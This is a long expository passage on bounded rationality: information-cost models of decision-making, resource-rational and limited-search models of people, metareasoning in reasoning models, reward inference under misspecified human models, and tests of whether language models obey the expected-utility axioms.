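In the mail sorter, thinking is measured in seconds. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure it in information instead. Suppose a courier who doesn't think picks one of eight routes at random. To settle on a particular route, the courier could rule out seven at once or halve the list three times. Ortega and Braun require the total amount of thinking to be the same either way, to depend only on the probabilities, and to be higher for less likely options. The only functions that meet these conditions are multiples of −ln p, where p is the option's probability.

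Let p0(a) be the agent's default policy, the probability of choosing action a without thinking, and p(a) its probability after thinking. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p0(a))

where U(a) is the expected utility of a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the default, and 1/β is its price. To find the maximum, we add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative for each action to zero:

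U(a) − (1/β)(ln(p(a)/p0(a)) + 1) − λ = 0

So ln(p(a)/p0(a)) equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action, which gives

p(a) ∝ p0(a) · exp(βU(a))

At β = 0 the agent follows its default, p0. If p0 is uniform, it cancels, leaving the noisy-rational model. The apparent noise then results from an optimal trade-off.

Take two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and let β = 1. With an even default, the agent chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If the default gives the better action only 10%, the probability is 0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9), or 23%. The net values show why it isn't worth changing more:

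| Default chance of the better action | Keep the default | Use the formula | Always choose the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.16 | −1.30 |

With the second default, the agent usually takes the worse action, which the noisy-rational model rules out. An uneven default can therefore explain why the couriers in the earlier example mostly take the bridge after a closure report. If their default is to take it 90% of the time, then at β = 0.05 they still take it 70% of the time, although the long route is worth more (80 against 53). People may plan this way. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes earlier work in which people looking for shortcuts weighed the time saved against the mental effort of leaving a familiar path.

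Ortega and Braun also apply their formula to the environment, where a negative β makes the agent give more weight to bad outcomes. As β approaches negative infinity, the agent plans for the worst case, like the robust planners discussed earlier. The extra weight on bad outcomes gives Ortega and Braun a simple account of Ellsberg's choices.

They acknowledge that Allais's choices are harder to explain. With an even default, the formula, like the noisy-rational model, always favours the option with the higher expected utility, so the majority can't change sides in the common-ratio pair. This holds even if β changes between the choices, as long as it stays positive.

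An uneven default can produce the switch. If people take the riskier option 70% of the time by default, and β times the advantage of the safer option is 1.6 in choice 1 and a quarter of that, 0.4, in choice 2, then 68% take the sure sum in choice 1 but only 39% take the safer option in choice 2. But the theory gives no reason for such a default, so assuming one would redescribe the Allais pattern rather than explain it.

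### People as planners with limited search

The information cost measures how far a choice is from the default, not how hard the choice was to work out. Two routes that are equally likely under the default have the same information cost, even if one is obvious and finding the other requires solving a maze.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make the same criticism of the noisy-rational model. In their example, a person chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the best route to the orange star is harder to find, though no longer than before, the person goes to the blue one. A noisy-rational learner cannot account for this change and could conclude that the person prefers blue. A learner that allowed for limited search could infer that the person still wants the orange star and suggest the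 first turn toward it.

Jacob and colleagues therefore model a person as running a search algorithm for a limited number of steps, k:

P(a) = Σ P(k) · P(a | k steps of search)

They estimate the person's rewards and the distribution of k together. This would usually take too much computation, since one would have to repeat the search for every possible k. With an anytime algorithm, however, a single long search includes all the shorter ones.

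They tested the model on three tasks:

- Mazes: for five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead, the model predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-rational model.
- Chess: it predicted 44.2% of people's moves, and a rival model that varied a different search setting predicted 43.8%.
- A game in which one player describes a colour and the other has to pick it out: accuracy was 84.0% against 83.9% for the noisy-rational version when they grouped players by skill, but 82.7% against 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

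The large gain came on data generated by the same kind of model. On data from real people, the model improved predictions slightly or not at all. Its estimates of k are more informative because they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time allowed per move, whereas noise parameters in the maze and colour tasks showed no such clear pattern.

Later systems have adopted the idea only in part. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that infers a demonstrator's intentions by working out which goals would lead a boundedly rational planner to act the same way. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still applies the noisy-rational formula to the estimated cost of the best plan. *Identifying Informative Environments* addresses the practical problem of choosing tasks that reveal a person's planning limits, since ordinary behaviour may not reveal them.

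### Agents that decide how long to think

An agent can also apply these ideas to its own planning, which researchers call metareasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the utility lost by deliberating. Suppose a robot estimates that one route has a utility of 80 and another 70. More planning has a 20% chance of showing that the second route's utility is 100, and an 80% chance of showing that it is 62.5. The robot would then get 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84 on average, so the planning is worthwhile if it reduces utility by less than 4. If the second route's utility could be at most 79, more planning would not improve the decision, because the robot would take the first route anyway.

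The calculation is harder when one computation is useful only because it makes another possible. A robot that considers only the immediate benefit of each computation may stop too soon.

Developers now face this problem with reasoning models, language models that generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as continuing after further steps are no longer expected to be worthwhile, and underthinking as stopping before that point. It proposes a separate controller that reassesses the need for more steps as the model works, because the question alone doesn't reliably predict how many a particular model will need. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) summarises work by Hammar and colleagues, who treat a model's repeated revision of its own answer as a stopping problem. Their threshold, like the house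 seller's, doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

Reasoning models don't yet manage this well by themselves. The same paper cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that models dividing a fixed token budget among several questions respond only weakly to the points each question is worth. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports better results from an agent that reasons explicitly about what work to do next. With three leading models and four benchmarks, the agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. But it also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

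### Can the costs explain anything?

If researchers can choose the assumed limits on computation after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In Ortega and Braun's formula, for any utilities and any β, a default proportional to p(a) · exp(−βU(a)) reproduces any set of choice probabilities p(a). A good fit in one situation is therefore no evidence for the theory. To test it, researchers have to measure the default and β separately or carry them over unchanged to a new situation.

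In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that resource-rational models assume different limits in different areas, such as time, memory or attention. They worry that this allows "just-so" theorising, and propose that all the models use the same limit, on how much information the mind can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind does have different limits, and that researchers must measure the ones they assume or test them on new data. They concede that researchers often estimate the penalty for using these resources by fitting it to behaviour, which makes the models hard to refute.

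Some of the work does pass a stricter test. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategies for choosing between bets whose payoffs people have to uncover one at a time. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the computer produced a strategy that nobody had described before, in which a person checks what each bet pays in that outcome and takes the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy for the kind of problem where it is optimal.

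### Does optimal thinking need more thinking?

A second objection is that an agent with too little time to find the best action has even less time to find the best way of thinking about it. In another commentary, Davis and Marcus argue that a serious theory of bounded rationality must assume that people make this trade-off optimally, and they consider that assumption plainly false.

The replies all deny that the agent solves the problem itself. In Ortega and Braun's account, the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already given people good strategies, which people then carry out. These strategies only need to work well on average, so a person may sometimes be too hasty and sometimes overthink. For Russell and Subramanian, the designer does the optimising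 before the machine starts.

This answers the objection of infinite regress, but the optimal program still has to come from design or evolution. Designers can find the best program for a simple mail sorter, but not for chess. Evolution doesn't guarantee an optimum either, and if people's strategies are only roughly optimal, it is harder to say which errors would count against the theory.

### When a simple rule is more accurate

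In resource-rational analysis, people usually accept a simple rule's lower accuracy because it saves effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study "ecological rationality" argue that a simple rule suited to its environment can be more accurate than a complex procedure, so it may be the better choice even when thinking takes no effort.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A robot wants to estimate the average delivery time on a street where it has made only four trips. Individual trips vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, while the true averages of different streets vary around the city average with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The expected squared errors are:

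| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Average of the four trips | 25 |
| City average, ignoring the four trips | 9 |
| Bayesian estimate with the correct prior | 6.6 |
| Bayesian estimate that assumes streets vary by 15 minutes | 20.3 |

The rule that ignores the street's own data beats the average of the four trips, and would continue to until the robot had made 12 trips. It loses to a Bayesian who knows how much streets vary, but easily beats one whose estimate of that variation is badly wrong. More computation wouldn't help the second Bayesian, because the mistake is in the prior.

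Lieder and Griffiths accept that simple rules can outperform complex ones and regard their theory as a version of ecological rationality. They define the best strategy as the one that does best on average across the environments consistent with what the agent has learned. But the average needs a probability for each environment, and those probabilities can be as wrong as the prior in the table. A robot that doesn't know how much streets vary could instead try both the simple rule and the Bayesian estimate on later trips and keep whichever predicts them better.

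## Learning what people want from choices that break the model

An agent can't observe what a person wants and has to infer it from their choices. It may therefore never discover that it has misjudged those wants, though it will soon see when it has predicted the person's next choice badly. Most designers have the agent infer wants with the noisy-rational model, so it can mistake people's systematic departures from that model for values.

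### Reward inference as Bayes' rule

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write the standard method as Bayes' rule with the noisy-rational model as the likelihood. After someone picks option c from a set of options, the learner updates its probability for each candidate reward function θ:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′))

Here r_θ(c) is the expected reward of c if θ is correct, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. When the choices are demonstrations of a task, such as driving, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

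Suppose a learner observes couriers after the closure report in the earlier example. It is given that they value arriving in 10 minutes at 100 and in 20 minutes at 80, and it must infer whether they value arriving in 40 minutes at 0 or at 75. With β = 0.05, a courier takes the bridge with probability 21% in the first case and 60% in the second. If the learner starts with even odds, seeing one courier take the bridge raises the probability of the second case to about 75%, and seeing three in a row raises it to 96%. If the couriers hate being late but distrust the traffic feed, more data of the same kind will make the learner more confident in a false conclusion.

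With only two options, A and B, the likelihood becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

with β absorbed into the scale of r. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, a paper on an alternative discussed below, describe it as the usual choice model for learning a reward from people's comparisons of a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy for this objective is Ortega and Braun's formula, with the original model as the default.

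Under Bradley–Terry, if 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, then A's reward is higher by 1. These gaps add, so if 73% also prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. Raters who judge one pair by accuracy and another by length can easily violate this, and then no single reward for each answer can reproduce their comparisons.

### The learner and the Allais pair

Consider a person who faces Kahneman and Tversky's two choices many times. She always takes the sure $3,000 in choice 1 and always takes the 20% chance of $4,000, over the 25% chance of $3,000, in choice 2. The learner assumes noisy-rational choice and has to estimate both her utilities and β. Setting the utility of nothing to 0, let

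x = β · (u(3,000) − 0.8 · u(4,000))

The log-odds that she takes the safer option are x in choice 1 and x/4 in choice 2. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the learner therefore gives her actual choices the probabilities σ(x) and σ(−x/4). Since x and −x/4 have opposite signs, no combination of utilities and β can make both probabilities greater than 1/2.

The best fit maximises the product of the two probabilities. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives σ(−x) = σ(x/4)/4, so x is about 1.72, and her two choices have probabilities of 85% and 39%. The fitted model treats her choices as erratic, although they have been consistent. It fits them barely better than a coin toss would, with a product of 0.33 compared with 0.25. An assistant that acted on the fitted utilities would pick the 25% chance of $3,000 for her, which she has turned down every time.

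The learner's estimate of her utilities depends on how often it observes each choice. More observations in the same proportions leave the estimate unchanged, but a different mix changes it. If the learner sees choice 2 four times as often as choice 1, the best fit is x = 0, which makes her equally likely to pick either option in both choices. If it sees choice 2 more often than that, x turns negative, and the assistant would take the gamble on $4,000 in both.

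### What a wrong model costs

Researchers can't check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one, so most test reward inference on simulated people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people by altering one part of a rational planner's calculation. For example, a myopic person discounts the future too heavily, and an optimist overrates the chances of good outcomes. They used 20 small random environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, and let the learner watch up to 30 steps at a time.

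When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. But when it modelled the person's bias correctly, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, for example, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever the reward, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (ln 4) it would get by giving all four equal probability. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, so the log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

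These benefits require an accurate model of the bias, but a rough one is often enough to avoid the harm. In many cases, a learner that modeled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

In the random environments, the bias that Chan and colleagues based on prospect theory was the only one that never improved inference. Their version transforms gains and losses but leaves probabilities unchanged. A person with this bias still maximises expected utility, but with different utilities, and so can't show the Allais pattern. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about probability weighting.

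A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at a marked goal, so she demonstrated one that crossed lava, although she could have avoided all the lava by staying away from the goal. The robot drew badly wrong conclusions about what she wanted. But such mistakes were often harmless, and in randomised tests the median loss was zero for every type of error about the options. They also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either of the two sets of options and the robot is equally likely to assume either one.

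### Which errors a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what a learner would conclude from unlimited data if its model of the person were wrong. In one of the three standard models they consider, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Learner's model of the person | The learned reward has the right best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
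|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly right | never |
| Noisy-rational | the person takes the best actions most often, and every action sometimes | the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | the only error is in the size of the bonus |

The noisy-rational model finds the best policies even when the person's errors take almost any form, as long as she chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. But a systematic bias can make a worse action the most frequent, as with the couriers who mostly take the bridge. If the learned reward must have exactly the right best policies, none of the three models can be wrong about how the person discounts the future or how she thinks the world works.

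Skalse and Abate allow rewards for any step in any state, so the noisy-rational model can fit any policy that takes every action at least occasionally. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right. A wrong model is easier to detect with the Allais pair, because the learner has to give $3,000 the same utility in both choices. The model then fits badly, and the designer can at least see that something is wrong.

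These results classify learned rewards only as right or wrong, without measuring the size of the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for limits on that size. They first show that when actions are continuous, for any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. The person they construct departs from the model only in a tiny window around the observed actions. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

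Their second result rules these cases out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has switched from vanilla to chocolate never switches back. If c measures how strongly the assumption holds, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person's policy and the model)

where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler and the average is over the states the person visits. A better model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount rate, but that bound is loose. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89 gets a bound of 3.6. For comparison, the divergence between taking an action 85% of the time and taking it 39% of the time is only about 0.45.

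The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players, then had a learner infer the pad's position from the policy's play. The learner used models of the player that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitating policy itself. The closer the model was to the players, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and small differences in the model never produced large errors. However, the learner had only one number to infer, and its models improved by moving straight towards the truth. Designers can't count on their models improving that way.

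### Separating values from biases

The studies above either tell the learner what kind of bias a person has or measure the damage when the learner is wrong about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't find the bias from behaviour alone, however much data it has.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions and so includes all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, the same actions could come from:

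- someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit
- a perfect planner who wants to do exactly what she does
- a perfectly perverse planner who wants the opposite and always picks the worst action for it

These explanations predict all the same behavior, so no further observation of the person can show which is right, but they imply completely different ways to help her.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations above are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is probably longer, though this is a conjecture, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts people's prices more for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is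 wrong, reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as reasonable planning, and that the data can't supply these assumptions. The theorem doesn't determine how strong those assumptions must be.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried fairly weak ones. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows her reward in some tasks or that she is close to optimal. A neural network then learned her way of planning. They simulated twelve demonstrators in small grid mazes: an optimal planner, five biased ones (such as procrastinators and overconfident planners), and a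 noisy version of each. The scores show how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning for the reward it had inferred:

| Learner | All twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network learns planning, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
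| Network learns planning, starts near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network learns planning, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The inferred rewards were almost useless without a starting point, as expected from the theorem. With one of the extra assumptions, learning the planner worked better than assuming an incorrect planner.

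Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic, because the exact planner did so much better with the optimal demonstrator. They concluded that using a neural network to imitate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Their averages are more favorable to the learned planners. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% with each of the six noise-free demonstrators, biased or not, and failed mainly with noisy ones. In these mazes a biased demonstrator usually still reached the best square, and the learner could infer most of what it needed from that. A bias that changes where people end up would be a harder test.

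### Changing the choice model or the objective

A designer who knows which bias to expect can put it into the likelihood. If the learner uses cumulative prospect theory with β = 0.05 and the parameters used earlier for the Allais pair, it gives the person's two choices probabilities of nearly 100% and 93%, instead of 85% and 39%. The robots that predicted people's choices with prospect theory and the models of planners with limited search are examples of the same approach. But two choices can't determine a value curve, a weighting curve and β, so the learner must estimate them from many other choices or use values estimated for other people.

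Ethayarajh and colleagues use prospect theory differently. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, without comparisons. The training maximises

- λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer
- λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

where r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and z is the average of r over the model's own answers. With β = 1, λ_D = 1 and z = 0.1, tripling the probability of a good answer raises its value from 0.48 to 0.73. Tripling it again raises the value only to 0.89.

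KTO takes three things from prospect theory: a reference point, diminishing sensitivity on both sides of it, and separate weights for good and bad outcomes. It replaces the theory's power function with σ because the exponent made training unstable. The developer sets the two weights, λ_D and λ_U, instead of measuring anyone's loss aversion. KTO leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that explains the Allais pattern, because people who rate an answer don't see the probabilities of the alternatives.

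On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from comparisons, even with up to 90% fewer good examples. This result suggests that KTO is useful for training, but it is weak evidence about the people who give the ratings. The "outcomes" in the formula are changes in log-probability, which no rater perceives. A much cruder objective, with rewards of +1 and −1, also matched direct preference optimization on every model except the largest. KTO also does not separate a rater's bias from what she values.

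### Choice models learned from data

Researchers can fit a flexible model to a large number of choices instead of choosing a theory. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which about 15,000 participants chose between gambles, and showed that fairly simple machine-learning models predict the choices well.

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model on a million calculations of the kind needed for expected values, and no human choices. A choice model built on its internal representations explained 70.8% of the variance in the choices13k data. The figure was 21.0% with representations from an untrained network and 61.4% when half of the training calculations had the wrong sign. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures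 from expected value could come mainly from calculation errors, which agrees with Oprea's interpretation of probability weighting. However, they still had to fit the final step to human choices, and that step can capture preferences as well as errors.

The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted participants' choices better than specialised theories did in nearly all of the experiments. Critics have objected that accurate prediction doesn't make it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, for example, found that it could recall far longer strings of digits than any person can.

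Other recent work tries to make such models easier to interpret. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) has a language model write out its reasoning, then rewards it for predicting what share of people will choose each gamble. The model predicts about as well as two other kinds of fine-tuned model. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tests predictions on 1,000 choices between lotteries described in words, which are closer to what an assistant would encounter.

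A good learned model may be enough for an agent that only needs to predict people. An agent that infers rewards gets only a more complete description of behaviour from the model, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the behaviour perfectly. Even if the model predicts the Allais pattern exactly, the agent still can't tell from it whether the pattern is a preference or a mistake.

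### Language models expect too much rationality

An assistant built on a language model already has some expectations about people before anyone fits a choice model to it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 of the choices13k problems. They compared the predictions with what people had chosen and with the option that had the highest expected value:

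| Predictions from | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| People's own choices | 0.48 | – |

The models predicted that people would almost always maximise expected value when they reasoned before answering. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to the ones people had made.

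Excess certainty explains part of the gap. A model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone would choose the same option. Real groups usually split, and even people who were rational apart from some random noise would not correlate perfectly with an all-or-nothing standard. But the models did much the same when asked directly what proportion of people would choose each option, so excess certainty is not the whole explanation.

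Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices in 47 cases from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because people also interpret each other's choices as rational. This makes the problem harder to notice, since a user who checks whether an assistant has understood somebody's choices is likely to make the same mistake.

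The models in that study date from 2024, but later tests gave similar results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of human participants in experiments on stock orders and demand forecasts. The models reproduced the effects found in the original experiments, but their decisions were, on average, closer to optimal than people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, which makes them poor stand-ins for people.

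Newer models are not simply too rational, because the way a prompt presents a purchase can also sway their choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models make 140,000 benchmark choices between standard and premium versions of products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt suggested pleasure, and people's choices shift in the same direction. In people, such cues should also make price matter less and quality matter more, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A developer who checked only how often the models chose the premium product would think they were good substitutes for people, then use them to predict responses to a price rise and get wrong answers.

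### Serving the choice or the preference behind it

Return to the person who always makes the usual choices in the Allais pair, and suppose she asks an assistant to choose for her. What it should do depends on how it interprets her past choices:

| Interpretation | Choice 1 | Choice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences to follow as they are | $3,000 for certain | 20% chance of $4,000 |
| Expected utility plus noise | $3,000 for certain | 25% chance of $3,000 |
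| Prospect theory, with probability weighting as a mistake | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

The last row keeps her value function, with an exponent of 0.88, but uses the stated probabilities. The gamble in choice 1 is then worth 0.8 × 1,478 = 1,183, slightly more than the sure $3,000, which is worth 1,148. An assistant that corrected her weighting would therefore turn down the sure $3,000, which she has always taken.

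Oprea's experiment suggests that probability weighting may be an error of calculation, which would be a reason to correct her. But Bernheim and colleagues found that the common-ratio effect persisted among people who had shown that they understood the payoffs and probabilities, which is a reason not to. While that is unsettled, the assistant can compare how much she would lose from each possible mistake. If the weighting is an error and the assistant follows her choice anyway, she loses about 3% of the value she could have had in choice 1. If the weighting is part of what she wants and the assistant overrides it, she gets 898 instead of 1,148, a loss of 22%. In this case the assistant should follow her choice unless it is very confident that she is mistaken. With other stakes, it could be better to correct her.

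The assistant could also show her that choice 2 is just choice 1 with a 75% chance of nothing added to both options, and ask whether she wants to change either answer. This is probably the best single remedy, because it gives the assistant information that her behaviour can't. But asking can influence her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant that explains the independence axiom persuasively may create the preference it reports. It should at least present the case for both answers, and treat a change of mind that lasts a week as better evidence than one she makes on the spot.

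Mistakes about facts are easier to handle, because the assistant can correct them without deciding what the person ought to value. If couriers take the bridge after a closure report, the assistant can tell them how often such reports have been right. Couriers who hate being late should then switch to the long route. If some couriers believe the figures and still take the bridge, the assistant has much stronger evidence than before that they don't mind being late.

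## Whether language-model agents obey the axioms

A language-model assistant that chooses for people may itself choose inconsistently. An engineer can look up the delivery robot's utility function and probabilities in its program. A language model has no separate part that holds either, so researchers have to infer them from its answers, much as economists do with people. Unlike economists, they can ask a model the same questions thousands of times, in any order, without including its earlier answers in the input.

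### Checks that need no correct answer

Nobody can mark a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow as right or wrong, but several such choices can contradict each other. *Sparks of Rationality* turns the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into tests of this kind:

- Completeness: the model answers each question twice, with the options swapped, and should pick the same option both times.
- Transitivity: the model compares three options two at a time, and its choices should not form a cycle.
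- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery over $30 and $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, it should switch to the lottery only once.
- Independence: the model chooses between two options, then between the same two mixed with a third, and should not change sides.

Swapping the options matters because a model that always answers "A" can look sensible on any single question. It fails the first test.

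The models tested were fairly small, open, and from 2024 and 2025, including two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo 3. Those that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answered directly. Reasoning also moved them towards maximising expected value. The smallest Qwen3 model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, and it showed hardly any probability weighting or loss aversion. The axioms don't require maximising expected value, since an expected-utility maximiser may also be averse to risk.

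The independence test was easy, though. In the published example, one option pays $30 with a 67% chance and the other pays $20 with the same chance, and both pay $10 otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model can pass by choosing the larger prize, so a high score is little evidence of how it would handle the Allais pair. A model that maximises expected value would also pass the harder Allais test, by taking the gamble on $4,000 both times.

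Most of the models were still ambiguity-averse when they reasoned. They almost always bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than on one with 50 balls in unknown proportions. In the most similar condition of Kocher and colleagues' experiment, only 61% of people chose the bet with known odds. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options. Preferring the known urn doesn't by itself violate expected utility, because the example bets pay only on red, and a Bayesian who thought the unknown urn held fewer red balls would choose the same way. A full test would also offer bets on black.

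### Option order and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

A language model turns internal scores into probabilities using the same exponential formula as the noisy-rational model. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the strength of a preference directly from the scores of open models. For the other models, they estimated it, mostly from repeated answers.

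All 12 models had perfect scores on two measures. They favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and as one portfolio gradually improved, their preference passed through indifference instead of jumping. They did much worse on two other measures. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a score of 1 means that the model gave the two letters equal probability and 0 means that it always chose the same letter. In the other, a third portfolio joined the menu that was clearly worse than both existing ones. A score of 1 means that it left the odds between those two unchanged. Some of the results were:

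| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's 0.301 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 5.6, for example from 50–50 to 85–15. This last measure, which Buchanan and Foster call "independence", tests the noisy-rational model, under which the odds between two options depend only on the utilities of those two options. People's choices often fail the same test. The independence axiom is a different condition, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

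An agent loses nothing by always picking the first of two identical portfolios, and Buchanan and Foster argue that option order matters in practice only when the model is close to indifferent. But they calculated the transitivity scores after averaging each question over both orders, which cancels most of the bias that remains in the answer when a user asks only once.

Every model was also averse to risk, some nearly four times as much as others. Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15% and one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, GPT-4o would choose the first and the smaller Qwen 3 model the second, according to the fitted formula. Both choices are consistent, but an investor who leaves the decision to a model also accepts that model's level of risk aversion.

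### Purchases in everyday language

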